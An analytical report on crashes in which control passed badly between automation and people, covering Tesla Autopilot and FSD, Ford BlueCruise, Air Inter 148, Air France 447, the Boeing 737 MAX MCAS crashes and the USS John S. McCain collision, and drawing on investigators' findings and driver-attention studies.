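In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove down a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph, mounted the kerb and crashed through the brick wall of a house. The crash killed a 76-year-old woman standing in the front room. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software was on. The NTSB's preliminary report found that he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*).

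The two accounts may be compatible. The software could have been on until the driver pressed the accelerator, and he could have believed that it was still controlling the car afterwards. Control would then have passed from machine to person without his noticing. He could also have pressed the accelerator when he meant to brake. A pedal sensor records how far he pressed, but its data cannot show which explanation is correct or rule out that he accelerated deliberately.

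The preliminary finding is strong evidence that the software did not initiate the acceleration, but weaker evidence about the car's design. If a car always responds to the accelerator, the driver can always use it to override the software, but can also accelerate by mistake. Whether a car should allow full acceleration on a residential street is a separate question from whether its software was steering badly. The regulator NHTSA is also investigating the crash, and the NTSB has yet to name a probable cause.

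### What investigators can establish

Recorded data is often more reliable than drivers' memories. The Philadelphia driver told police she had been driving no faster than 64 mph. The San Antonio driver told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", but the camera showed him looking at the screen for four of the last five seconds.

Witnesses with nothing to hide can also be wrong. In San Antonio, another driver changed lanes to avoid the Honda shortly before the Ford hit it. The NTSB's preliminary report recorded her statement that the Honda's tail lights and hazard lights were off. For the final report, investigators examined the bulbs and found a stretched filament, which showed that a brake or parking light had been on at impact. They also had police video of a flashing hazard light. They concluded that at least some of the lights had probably been on, which made it easier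 to argue that an attentive driver would have noticed the car.

Investigators still depend heavily on the manufacturer for data. Ford had to retrieve and decode the BlueCruise recordings, and without its help neither the police nor the NTSB could have determined whether the system was on. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a post on an owners' forum two weeks after it happened, and of the Philadelphia crash from the investigators a month after it happened.

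The investigators never interviewed either Ford driver. They had the San Antonio driver's statements to the police and to Ford, and the Philadelphia driver's brief statement to police that the car was in "auto drive". The NTSB concluded that both drivers relied too much on the automation, citing their long glances away, their earlier alerts and their failure to respond. But drivers without automation also read navigation screens and use phones. Investigators would need to know how these two drivers behaved when driving by hand to show that the automation made them less attentive.

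The NTSB partly fills this gap with studies in which drivers did more non-driving tasks while using Level 2 systems. These studies make overreliance a plausible explanation, but they describe drivers in general. The evidence for overreliance is stronger in the San Antonio crash, where the driver was sober, had driven his car for almost 12,000 miles and seemed to understand the system. In Philadelphia, alcohol, a phone and speeding could have caused the same crash in a car without BlueCruise.

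### Whether inattention explains a crash

The NTSB's statements of probable cause for the Tempe crash and both Ford crashes begin with a person's failure to respond. That is a reasonable causal claim for the San Antonio crash, because the driver ahead of the Ford saw the Honda and changed lanes. The Ford driver could probably have done the same if he had been watching.

It doesn't explain why his car let him look away for so long. The crash could also have been avoided if an alert had responded to repeated short glances, if the car's sensors had recognised a stationary car, or if the Honda had not been stopped in the lane. The NTSB listed the car's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. It also found that Ford's monitoring system did not effectively reduce distraction, but left that system out of its statement of probable cause for both crashes.

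The complacency experiments suggest that inattention is also a predictable result of the job these designs give people. The NTSB itself writes that decades of research show that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation, and that instructions and warnings have limited effect. If so, designers should expect many drivers to look away, and a few to do so just as a stationary car comes into view. Blaming the driver identifies who failed in a particular crash, but does little to help estimate how often such failures will happen or to prevent them.

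Treating the automation as the whole explanation would be equally misleading. In the press release announcing its findings, the NTSB (2026) said that overreliance had contributed to both crashes and did not mention that the Philadelphia driver had been drinking. But its statement of probable cause for that crash puts alcohol first. The agency describes alcohol, disengagement and speeding as "potentially interacting factors" and does not try to measure how much each contributed. Nobody could measure that from a single crash, because it can't be rerun with a sober driver or with BlueCruise switched off.

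## Investigations of aircraft and ship accidents

Most of the drivers in these road crashes had no special training for failures of the automation, and nobody beside them was responsible for catching their mistakes. Airline pilots and naval bridge crews train for emergencies and work in teams, but investigators have documented all four kinds of failed handoff among them.

### Air Inter 148: one number and two descents

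On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Pilots used the same autopilot dial and display window to set an angle in degrees in "flight path angle" mode and a rate in feet per minute in "vertical speed" mode. A descent angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33".

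The captain had told his co-pilot that the approach required an angle of 3.3 degrees. At normal approach speed, an aircraft on that slope loses about 800 feet per minute, but this one lost 3,300. It began its descent from 5,000 feet, 11.2 nautical miles from a radio beacon near the runway, and hit the mountain at 2,620 feet, 8.2 miles from the beacon. On a 3.3-degree slope, it would have lost about 350 feet per nautical mile (6,076 × tan 3.3°) and been at about 3,950 feet after three miles, more than 1,200 feet above the summit.

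The French commission of investigation reconstructed the last minutes of the flight in its *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (Ministry of Transport and Tourism, 1993).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:19:15 | The co-pilot repeats a warning that the aircraft is turning too tightly to line up with the runway |
| 18:19:39 | The descent begins |
| 18:19:56 | The landing gear locks down, and the vertical speed display is amber, with its needle at the end of the scale |
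| 18:20:09 | The captain notices the high airspeed and starts to extend the airbrakes |
| 18:20:19 | The aircraft is about 550 feet below the minimum altitude for its position |
| 18:20:21 | The captain remarks that they will have to watch the descent |
| 18:20:36 | An automatic voice announces "two hundred", the height above the ground in feet |
| 18:20:37 | The aircraft hits the mountain |

The commission considered two explanations "quite probable". The captain may have forgotten to change the autopilot's mode, or pressed an identical button nearby, and so wrongly believed that it was in angle mode. Or he may have known that it was in vertical speed mode but dialled "33" from memory, because he had worked out that number earlier. Only the first explanation involves mode confusion. The commission could not rule out an equipment fault but thought one very improbable.

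The numerals in the window were three times as large as the letters identifying the mode. The mode button was in the centre of the panel and the dial was some distance to the right, so a busy pilot could skip the button and still start the descent. Airbus taught pilots to confirm their selections on the main flight display, but that display did not show the selected rate or angle.

Both pilots were fully licensed, but the captain had only 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61. A second pilot is a weak safeguard against an error if both are concentrating on something else. The co-pilot correctly pointed out that they were off to one side of the approach, but his remarks kept the captain's attention on the sideways error, and neither made the height check due nine miles from the beacon.

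In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) tested how easily pilots notice this error. Twelve airline pilots flew approaches in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, believing the study was about a new display for landing in poor visibility. On the fourth approach, an experimenter acting as co-pilot set a descent of 3,200 feet per minute instead of 3.2 degrees. Only two pilots intervened early enough to have avoided the ground at Strasbourg. Six took over about 500 feet above the simulated ground, after losing some 2,800 feet, and four crashed.

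All 12 pilots were concerned about the growing speed and rate of descent, but only one recognized that the aircraft was in the wrong mode. Some asked for speed brakes, which the Air Inter captain had also extended. Experience made no significant difference, although 12 pilots are too few to rule out a moderate effect. None had flown an A320 before, and the experimenter in the second seat did not help them, so the results probably overstate how often a normal crew would miss the error.

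The commission listed poor teamwork, the pilots' failure to monitor the descent, and weaknesses in the controls and displays as causes, without ranking them. Prosecutors later charged several people, including Airbus's former chief engineer over the design, but the court acquitted him, FlightGlobal reported. His acquittal does not rule out that the design made the error more likely.

Airbus changed the window to show vertical speed in four digits, such as "-3300", according to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*. This should help under either explanation, because even a pilot who dials the number from memory will see four digits where he expected two. Air Inter stopped pairing two pilots who were both new to the A320.

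The aircraft also lacked a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is descending dangerously towards terrain. Air Inter had decided against fitting one after trials produced many false alarms. In a simulation of the accident, the first useful alarm sounded 18 seconds before impact. An average crew needs about 6 seconds to react and the autopilot another 7 to stop the descent, which leaves 5 seconds. But the commission warned against concluding that the alarm would have saved this flight. The system then available could have produced false alarms for two minutes on the same approach, and the crew might well have ignored a real one after that.

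### Air France 447: a handoff without notice

Air France Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when its autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

Ice crystals probably blocked the Airbus A330's pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

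| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | One co-pilot takes control and soon pulls the nose up |
| 0:11 | The other says that they have lost the speeds |
| 0:46 | A stall warning begins and sounds continuously for 54 seconds |
| About 1:05 | The aircraft reaches nearly 38,000 feet and begins to fall |
| 1:38 | The captain returns |
| 1:40 | The stall warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled |
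| Soon after 2:00 | The pilot flying lowers the nose slightly, and the warning starts again |
| 4:23 | The recordings end |

The handoff also changed how the aircraft responded to its pilots. On an Airbus, computers translate the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces, using a set of rules called a flight-control law. Under "normal law", the computers limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the airflow separates from the wing and lift falls, which is called a stall. The limit lets a pilot pull the stick all the way back without stalling.

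When the speed readings disagreed, the computers switched to "alternate law", which did not have this protection, so pulling back on the stick could now stall the aircraft. The aircraft also rolled more readily when the pilot moved the stick sideways, and he spent the first half-minute correcting the roll. Formal analysis is meant to find mode changes like this, where the same input starts to have a different effect. The other co-pilot read out the message about alternate law within about 20 seconds, but the two did not discuss what it meant.

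The stall warning gave the crew misleading feedback. When all the measured speeds were below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and could not trigger the warning. In the deep stall, air met the probes at such a steep angle that they measured speeds this low. Lowering the nose was the right response, but when the pilot did so, the measured speeds rose and the warning started again. Pulling the nose back up could silence it. The crew may have concluded that lowering the nose was making matters worse.

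This design cannot explain why the pilot flying kept making nose-up inputs in the first minute, though, when the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds before it stopped. The BEA noted that the flight director, which shows pilots where to point the aircraft, disappeared and reappeared several times and may have encouraged him to pull up. It also found that neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, so the problem was missing training rather than the fading of unused skills that Bainbridge worried about.

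The crew realistically had less than the full four minutes to recover, because the aircraft left the conditions in which it could fly normally within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting. The BEA thought that after that, only an exceptionally purposeful crew who understood the situation might have recovered. The aircraft had been flying level when the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots could have kept it level by holding roughly the same pitch and engine power. The speed on the left-hand display was correct again after 29 seconds. The handoff was late because it came without notice and left a startled crew less than a minute to understand it. But a correct response would still have saved the aircraft, whereas the driver of the Xiaomi car near Tongling may not have been able to prevent the crash.

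Having three pilots didn't solve the problem. The co-pilot who was monitoring the flight noticed the climb and told his colleague to descend. But the two sidesticks on an Airbus are not mechanically linked, so he could not feel that his colleague was still pulling back. The captain returned just as the warning stopped, so he had missed the events that would have explained the instrument readings in front of him.

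The BEA blamed both the equipment and the crew. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes its list of causes, which includes an inconsistency in measured airspeeds and "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". Flying's *The Final Chapter* attributes almost the whole chain of events to training and expectations. Critics of the design point instead to the probes, the stall warning and the unlinked sidesticks. The case against the crew is strongest for the first minute, when the stall warning was working. After that, even a competent crew would have had poor evidence from the instruments.

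European regulators required airlines to replace the type of probe fitted to the aircraft. Airlines and regulators also added training in manual flight at high altitude and changed stall recovery training so that pilots now learn to reduce the angle of attack first. Earlier training often emphasised adding power and losing as little height as possible.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: software that repeated its action

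Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both aircraft, a faulty sensor activated software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down. The pilots felt this happening and repeatedly tried to stop it.

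Creedy (2019) explains in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* that Boeing added MCAS so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s when its nose was too high. The software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that sets the aircraft's balance, or trim. Pilots could also move it with electric switches on the control column.

MCAS operated when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were up and a single sensor indicated a high angle of attack. It could then move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in just under ten seconds, pushing the nose down. MCAS stopped when a pilot used the trim switches, but started again if the sensor still indicated a high angle five seconds after the pilot released them. If the pilot only partly reversed the movement each time, MCAS would trim the nose further and further down.

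On earlier 737s, a pilot could also stop automatic nose-down trim by pulling back on the column. Boeing disabled this cut-out for MCAS because it had designed the software for situations in which pilots would normally be pulling back. Pilots who pulled back by reflex could therefore no longer stop unwanted trim that way. Two switches still cut electrical power to the stabiliser motor, but pilots had to identify the problem before they would think to use them.

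Before certification, Boeing assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser by about 1.1 degrees in that time, less than half its full movement. Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. The NTSB also found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond when the same sensor failure set off several other alerts. Boeing had therefore based its estimate on an isolated fault, but the accident crews also had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings.

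The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported that a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. Soon after take-off the crew raised the flaps, and MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then gave control to the first officer, whose shorter trim inputs did not fully reverse each movement. According to an unsigned web page, *Lion Air Flight 610*, the first officer pulled on the column with 103 pounds of force near the end of the flight. Boeing had assumed that overriding the system would "not require exceptional piloting skill or strength".

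The Ethiopian crew knew more than the Lion Air crew, because Boeing and the FAA had told airlines after the Lion Air crash that pilots should respond to such movements of the stabiliser with the cut-out switches. Ethiopia's investigators traced the stabiliser's position in their 2019 preliminary report, where lower numbers mean that it was pushing the nose further down.

| Time (UTC) | Cause of the movement | Stabiliser position (units) |
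|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:12 | Pilot's trim switch | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| 05:40:20 | MCAS | 2.4 to 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | Pilot's trim switch | 0.4 to 2.3 |
| 05:40:41 | MCAS, after the crew has cut power to the motor | No movement |
| 05:43:11 | Two brief presses of the pilot's trim switch | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 05:43:20 | MCAS | 2.3 to 1.0 |

The first officer called for the cut-out switches 35 seconds after MCAS first activated. The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disabled the pilots' electric trim and left the stabiliser far from its original position. The crew now had to move the stabiliser by hand, using a wheel connected to the tail by cables. The first officer tried and said it wasn't working.

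The wheel was hard to turn partly because the pilots were pulling back to keep the nose up, which increased the load on the mechanism that moves the stabiliser. The aircraft was also accelerating because the engines were still at take-off power, and air loads grow with the square of speed. All else being equal, they are about 85 per cent greater at 340 knots, the aircraft's maximum operating speed, than at 250 knots (340² ÷ 250² ≈ 1.85). The pilots could have reduced the load by briefly letting the nose drop, but they were close to the ground. They apparently restored electrical power instead. Five seconds after their last trim input, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed less than a minute later.

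Indonesia's safety committee, the KNKT, identified nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. Its *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) covers the reliance on one sensor, Boeing's failure to tell pilots about MCAS, poor maintenance, and weaknesses in how the crew flew by hand, used checklists and shared the work. In Molloy's summary of the finding, *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), Boeing started the chain of events, but it led to a crash only because of other failures.

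Investigators disagreed more openly about the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopia's final report, in 2022, concentrated on MCAS and the sensor. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had caused the nose-down movements but wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and failure to manage engine power. Slowing down would have made the trim wheel easier to turn. But the crew identified the right switches in about half a minute, with alarms sounding, and still could not undo what the software had done. The procedure was a fragile safeguard because it worked only if the pilots also trimmed fully before using the switches and kept their speed down.

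Regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and stay off if they disagree. It can now activate only once each time the aircraft reaches a high angle of attack, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training for MAX pilots, which helps them recognise a fault. With the new limits on MCAS, pilots' first response no longer has to be perfect.

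### USS John S. McCain: steering at the wrong station

On 21 August 2017, the crew of the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* reported that they had lost steering, although nothing was wrong with it. The ship was overtaking a tanker, the *Alnic MC*, in the Singapore Strait. At 5:19 a.m., according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the commanding officer saw that the helmsman was having trouble steering and controlling the engines at the same time. He ordered the crew to transfer throttle control to a second sailor at the neighbouring station, the lee helm, but they accidentally transferred steering control as well.

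The helmsman had been holding the rudder between 1 and 4 degrees to the right to counter the current. The transfer of steering to the lee helmsman returned the rudder to the centre, and the ship began to drift left. At about 5:21, the helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The lee helmsman now had control of the steering but thought the helmsman had it, and everyone else on the bridge acted as though the system had failed.

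The transfer had also separated the throttles for the left and right propeller shafts, which the crew had been controlling together. When the commanding officer ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman reduced only the left one. The Navy's investigation found that the right shaft stayed at the 20-knot setting for another 68 seconds, turning the ship further left, towards the tanker. Sailors in a compartment near the stern eventually took over the steering, and the lee helmsman matched the throttles, but too late to prevent a collision. WorkBoat's *NTSB releases report on Navy destroyer John S McCain* reported that the ships collided at 5:24, killing 10 sailors and injuring 48.

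The commanding officer had given the helmsman help, and the handoff went wrong in the process. With more people on the bridge, control could also move between more stations, and nobody established which station controlled the steering. Several of the sailors on watch were on temporary assignment from another ship with a different steering system.

The steering on the destroyer John S McCain was in "backup manual" mode, in which one station could take control without the other's agreement. GlobalSpec notes that this mode removed a safeguard against accidental transfers. The crew also controlled the steering and throttles on touchscreens, with no physical wheel or lever to show who was controlling what. The NTSB concluded in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) that the touchscreen design had made the crew's errors more likely.

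The NTSB nevertheless named the Navy's lack of effective oversight as the probable cause, because it had led to insufficient training and poor procedures on the bridge. It listed the crew's confusion and the backup mode as contributing factors. Singapore's investigators also emphasised training. Naval Today's *‘Sudden turn’ of USS John S McCain caused fatal collision* reports that they found the crew had not recognised how the transfer worked. The Navy's investigation placed more weight on the commanding officer and his watch team. The accounts agree closely on the events but differ on how far up the chain of command the cause lies.

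Poor training is a convincing explanation, since a crew who knew the system would probably have checked the other station. But several watchkeepers were also severely fatigued, as the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'* reported, and tired people make mistakes even on systems they know well. The NTSB recommended that the Navy use the backup mode only in emergencies and improve the design of its controls. The Navy decided to replace the touchscreen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones. Sailors can see and feel the position of two levers, so they are less likely to move only one by mistake.

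### Flights that ended safely

Accident files leave out most safe flights, but other records give some idea of how often crews had the same problems and landed safely. The French commission estimated that about once every 100,000 flying hours, A320 crews confused the descent modes and did not notice for some time. Airlines had flown the aircraft for about 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992, which implies about 14 such errors, compared with one crash. The estimate is rough because it depends on reported incidents.

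The commission found at least two earlier incidents very similar to the Air Inter crash. Johnson and Pritchett report that in one, at Gatwick in 1988, a pilot wanted a three-degree descent but had the autopilot in vertical speed mode. A ground proximity warning sounded, and he broke off the approach. Neither Airbus nor the certification authorities knew of either incident before the investigation. One airline had already forbidden its pilots to use the angle mode because it did not want to pay for the extra training. Another analysed its flight recordings well enough to study such errors in detail but kept the results private, partly to protect an agreement with its staff.

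Accident files can also leave out flights on which a warning worked. Between 1983 and 1991, a confidential US reporting system received 64 reports from crews who had experienced a ground proximity alert. According to the FAA, in at least 35 reports the crew said the alert had prevented an accident.

The BEA examined more than a dozen earlier flights on which Airbus crews had lost reliable airspeed at high altitude, and all had continued safely. So this kind of handoff is usually survivable, and probe icing can't by itself explain why Flight 447 crashed. But the flights differed in the length of the fault, the turbulence and the warnings, so the comparison does not show that Flight 447's crew were unusually bad.

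The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew, joined in the cockpit by an off-duty pilot, flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They used the cut-out switches, trimmed by hand and landed safely in Jakarta. According to the Indonesian findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, their entry in the aircraft's log did not mention that the control column had shaken or that they had used the procedure for unwanted trim. Neither the mechanics nor the next crew received that information.

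Only three flights are publicly known on which a faulty sensor repeatedly activated MCAS, and two of them crashed. The third shows that pilots could override MCAS, but it is weak evidence that they could be relied on to do so. The thousands of uneventful MAX flights before the first crash do not show this either, because the pilots on those flights did not have to override MCAS.

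## Crash records and observation of drivers on public roads

The US regulator NHTSA has looked for patterns across hundreds of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a partial automation system. Other researchers have filmed ordinary drivers, surveyed owners, and compared the crash rates of cars with and without partial automation.

### The crashes NHTSA reviewed

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles at the scene of an earlier incident. Most happened after dark, at scenes with emergency lights, flares or road cones. By the time the agency closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside 489 and sorted the other 467 into three groups, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). The full breakdown is in NHTSA's *Additional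 Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, usually on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently cancelled the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside: another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Set aside: too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Set aside: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
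| Set aside: test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Set aside: other | 37 | 0 |

Full Self-Driving, or FSD, is a more capable Tesla system that also steers on city streets, but it is still Level 2.

The evidence is better for the 446 crashes that happened up to August 2022, which analysts studied using video, vehicle logs and event data recorders. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts.

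Many of the drivers in the frontal crashes would have had time to stop if they had been watching the road. NHTSA's analysts could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the earlier batch. It was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for at least 10 seconds. It was visible for 2 to 5 seconds in 42 and for less than 2 seconds in 8.

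Five seconds is enough for an attentive driver, but without much margin. At 70 mph, it leaves her about 2.8 seconds to start braking, close to the average takeover time in published experiments. With two or three seconds, she could slow down or perhaps swerve, but she could not stop. In its closing summary, NHTSA says all 211 frontal crashes left adequate time to "avoid or mitigate" the collision. That is convincing for the 59 crashes, but in the eight where the hazard was visible for less than two seconds, a driver could probably have done little more than reduce the damage.

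In 135 incidents for which NHTSA could identify the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78 per cent steered that late or not at all. A car travelling at 70 mph still hits a stationary vehicle at about 52 mph if the driver brakes hard only in the last second before impact.

These percentages are good evidence that the drivers were not supervising the car as a Level 2 system requires, although NHTSA did not compare them with similar crashes by people driving manually, some of whom also brake late.

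### Control returned in the last second

In 16 crashes at emergency and roadworks scenes, Autopilot stopped controlling the car on average less than one second before impact, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). At 65 mph, a car covers 29 metres in a second, which is too short a distance for any driver to look up, understand the situation and stop.

If Autopilot had stayed on for the last second, the outcome of these crashes would probably have been much the same, because the more important failure happened earlier. Where NHTSA had video, the scene had been visible for an average of 8 seconds before impact. For most of that time, the car kept driving towards stopped vehicles and gave no sign that the driver would have to brake. A collision warning sounded in most of the crashes, but only immediately before impact, and automatic emergency braking intervened in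 about half.

Late disengagement can skew crash statistics, because a count of only the crashes with Autopilot on at the moment of impact could miss some in which it switched off just before. The US reporting rule avoids this by including crashes in which the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

The drivers had mostly satisfied Tesla's attention checks, which relied on detecting hands on the steering wheel. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, the cars had detected hands on the wheel before the collision, yet no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine of the 11 drivers had received no attention alert until the final minute, and four of those nine had received none at all since last switching Autopilot on. In a wider group of 43 crashes, NHTSA found that 37 drivers had their hands on the wheel during the last second. Drivers could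 therefore pass the checks without watching the road.

### Accidental steering overrides

In 111 crashes, drivers appear to have cancelled the automatic steering without realising it while the cruise control stayed on, the dangerous combination from the state-machine example. Some drivers pushed the wheel hard enough to cancel the automatic steering at once, while others made several small movements that together changed the car's direction. Usually, a single car left the road.

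In the earlier batch, 43 of the 55 override crashes happened less than five seconds after the automatic steering cancelled. In that time, the driver had to notice the change, realize she was now responsible for steering, and correct the car's course. None of the 111 crashes was fatal. The 55 in the earlier batch caused one recorded injury, compared with 49 in the 143 frontal crashes.

NHTSA writes cautiously that drivers "may have" made these overrides inadvertently or unknowingly. A log can record the force on the steering wheel and when the automated steering cancelled, but not what the driver intended. Some drivers may have taken over deliberately and then steered badly. But when a car drifts out of its lane with the cruise control on, the easier explanation is that the driver thought the car was steering itself.

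Autopilot's design probably contributed. Comparable systems that NHTSA tested from other manufacturers let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed lane centring by themselves. Autopilot resisted the adjustment and then switched off its automatic steering. NHTSA argued that this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It also called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak attention checks with a system that did so much of the driving.

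### What changed after the recall

Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars in December 2023, although it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026). The remedy was a five-part software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the parts and the agency's doubts about them.

| Problem | What Tesla changed |
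|---|---|
| Mode confusion | Optional "single pull" setting, in which overriding the steering also cancels cruise control |
| Use away from motorways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and other traffic controls |
| Drivers losing attention just after switching Autopilot on | More monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers losing attention later | One-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
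| Alerts too easy to miss | Larger text, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y |

The fix for accidental overrides was a new setting, but cars already on the road kept the old one after the update unless the owner chose the new one in a menu. Drivers could also switch back, and NHTSA's testers did so while driving. When the testers covered the cabin camera, they could find no difference between the old and new software in when the attention warnings began.

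NHTSA opened a new inquiry into the remedy for recall 23V838 in April 2024, after finding 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved low grip and five apparently involved steering overrides. None caused a recorded injury, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024).

The 20 crashes show that the remedy did not eliminate the problem, but they are weak evidence of whether it helped. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these three types in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. The 20 later crashes occurred over a little more than four months, or fewer than five a month. This apparently large improvement is uncertain because the later count was preliminary, some reports may not have arrived, and Tesla did not install the update in every car on the first day. A fair comparison needs the miles driven on Autopilot with and without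 the update, which NHTSA asked Tesla to provide.

Overrides made up about a quarter of the crashes both before and after the recall, as one would expect if most owners had left the single-pull setting off. But five crashes are far too few to confirm that they did.

By January 2026, 98.8 per cent of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Digital Trends points out that this doesn't prove the update worked. The outlet's October 2026 timeline of the investigations gives no outcome for the inquiry into the update.

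### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

A separate inquiry concerns whether FSD warns drivers when visibility is too poor for its cameras. Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, so FSD now depends on cameras to detect the road and other traffic. The software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the picture and alert the driver.

NHTSA opened its inquiry into crashes involving Tesla's FSD in poor visibility in October 2024. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD failed to detect that visibility was poor, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the inquiry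 now covers about 3.2 million cars and that investigators are checking whether six more crashes fit the same pattern.

Tesla began work on an improved detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

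In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, with answers due by 12 August. The agency's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) states that the drivers may not have known that visibility had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. If so, these were unnoticed handoffs. The agency also asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Without a chime, a driver who is looking away could easily miss the alert. Digital Trends still described the inquiry as active in October 2026.

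The count of nine crashes in a fleet of millions is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency thought this could have led to under-reporting.

### What drivers do with the system on

Researchers who film ordinary trips can observe drivers who never crash. Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, studied 290 occasions when drivers switched off Autopilot on a motorway without an emergency. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time than when driving by hand. Most often they looked down or towards the centre of the dashboard for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22 per cent of those glances lasted more than two seconds. The length of their glances at the road hardly changed.

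The comparison involves the same drivers on the same trips, so differences between people who buy automation and people who don't cannot explain the result. But drivers chose when to use Autopilot and when to turn it off. Some may have looked away because the road was empty and taken over as it became busier, which would exaggerate the effect of the automation.

Drivers' habits also change as they use automation. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts, ten of whom had a Volvo with lane centring. After a month, those ten were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel or using a phone, as at the start. The sample is small, but a fifteen-minute simulator session would probably miss this kind of change.

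The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reported a similar study in 2024. Fourteen people who were new to Autopilot drove 12,161 miles with it and received 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. About half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, presumably because the driver wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Such frequent warnings may keep some drivers attentive, but they can also teach people to nudge the wheel without looking up.

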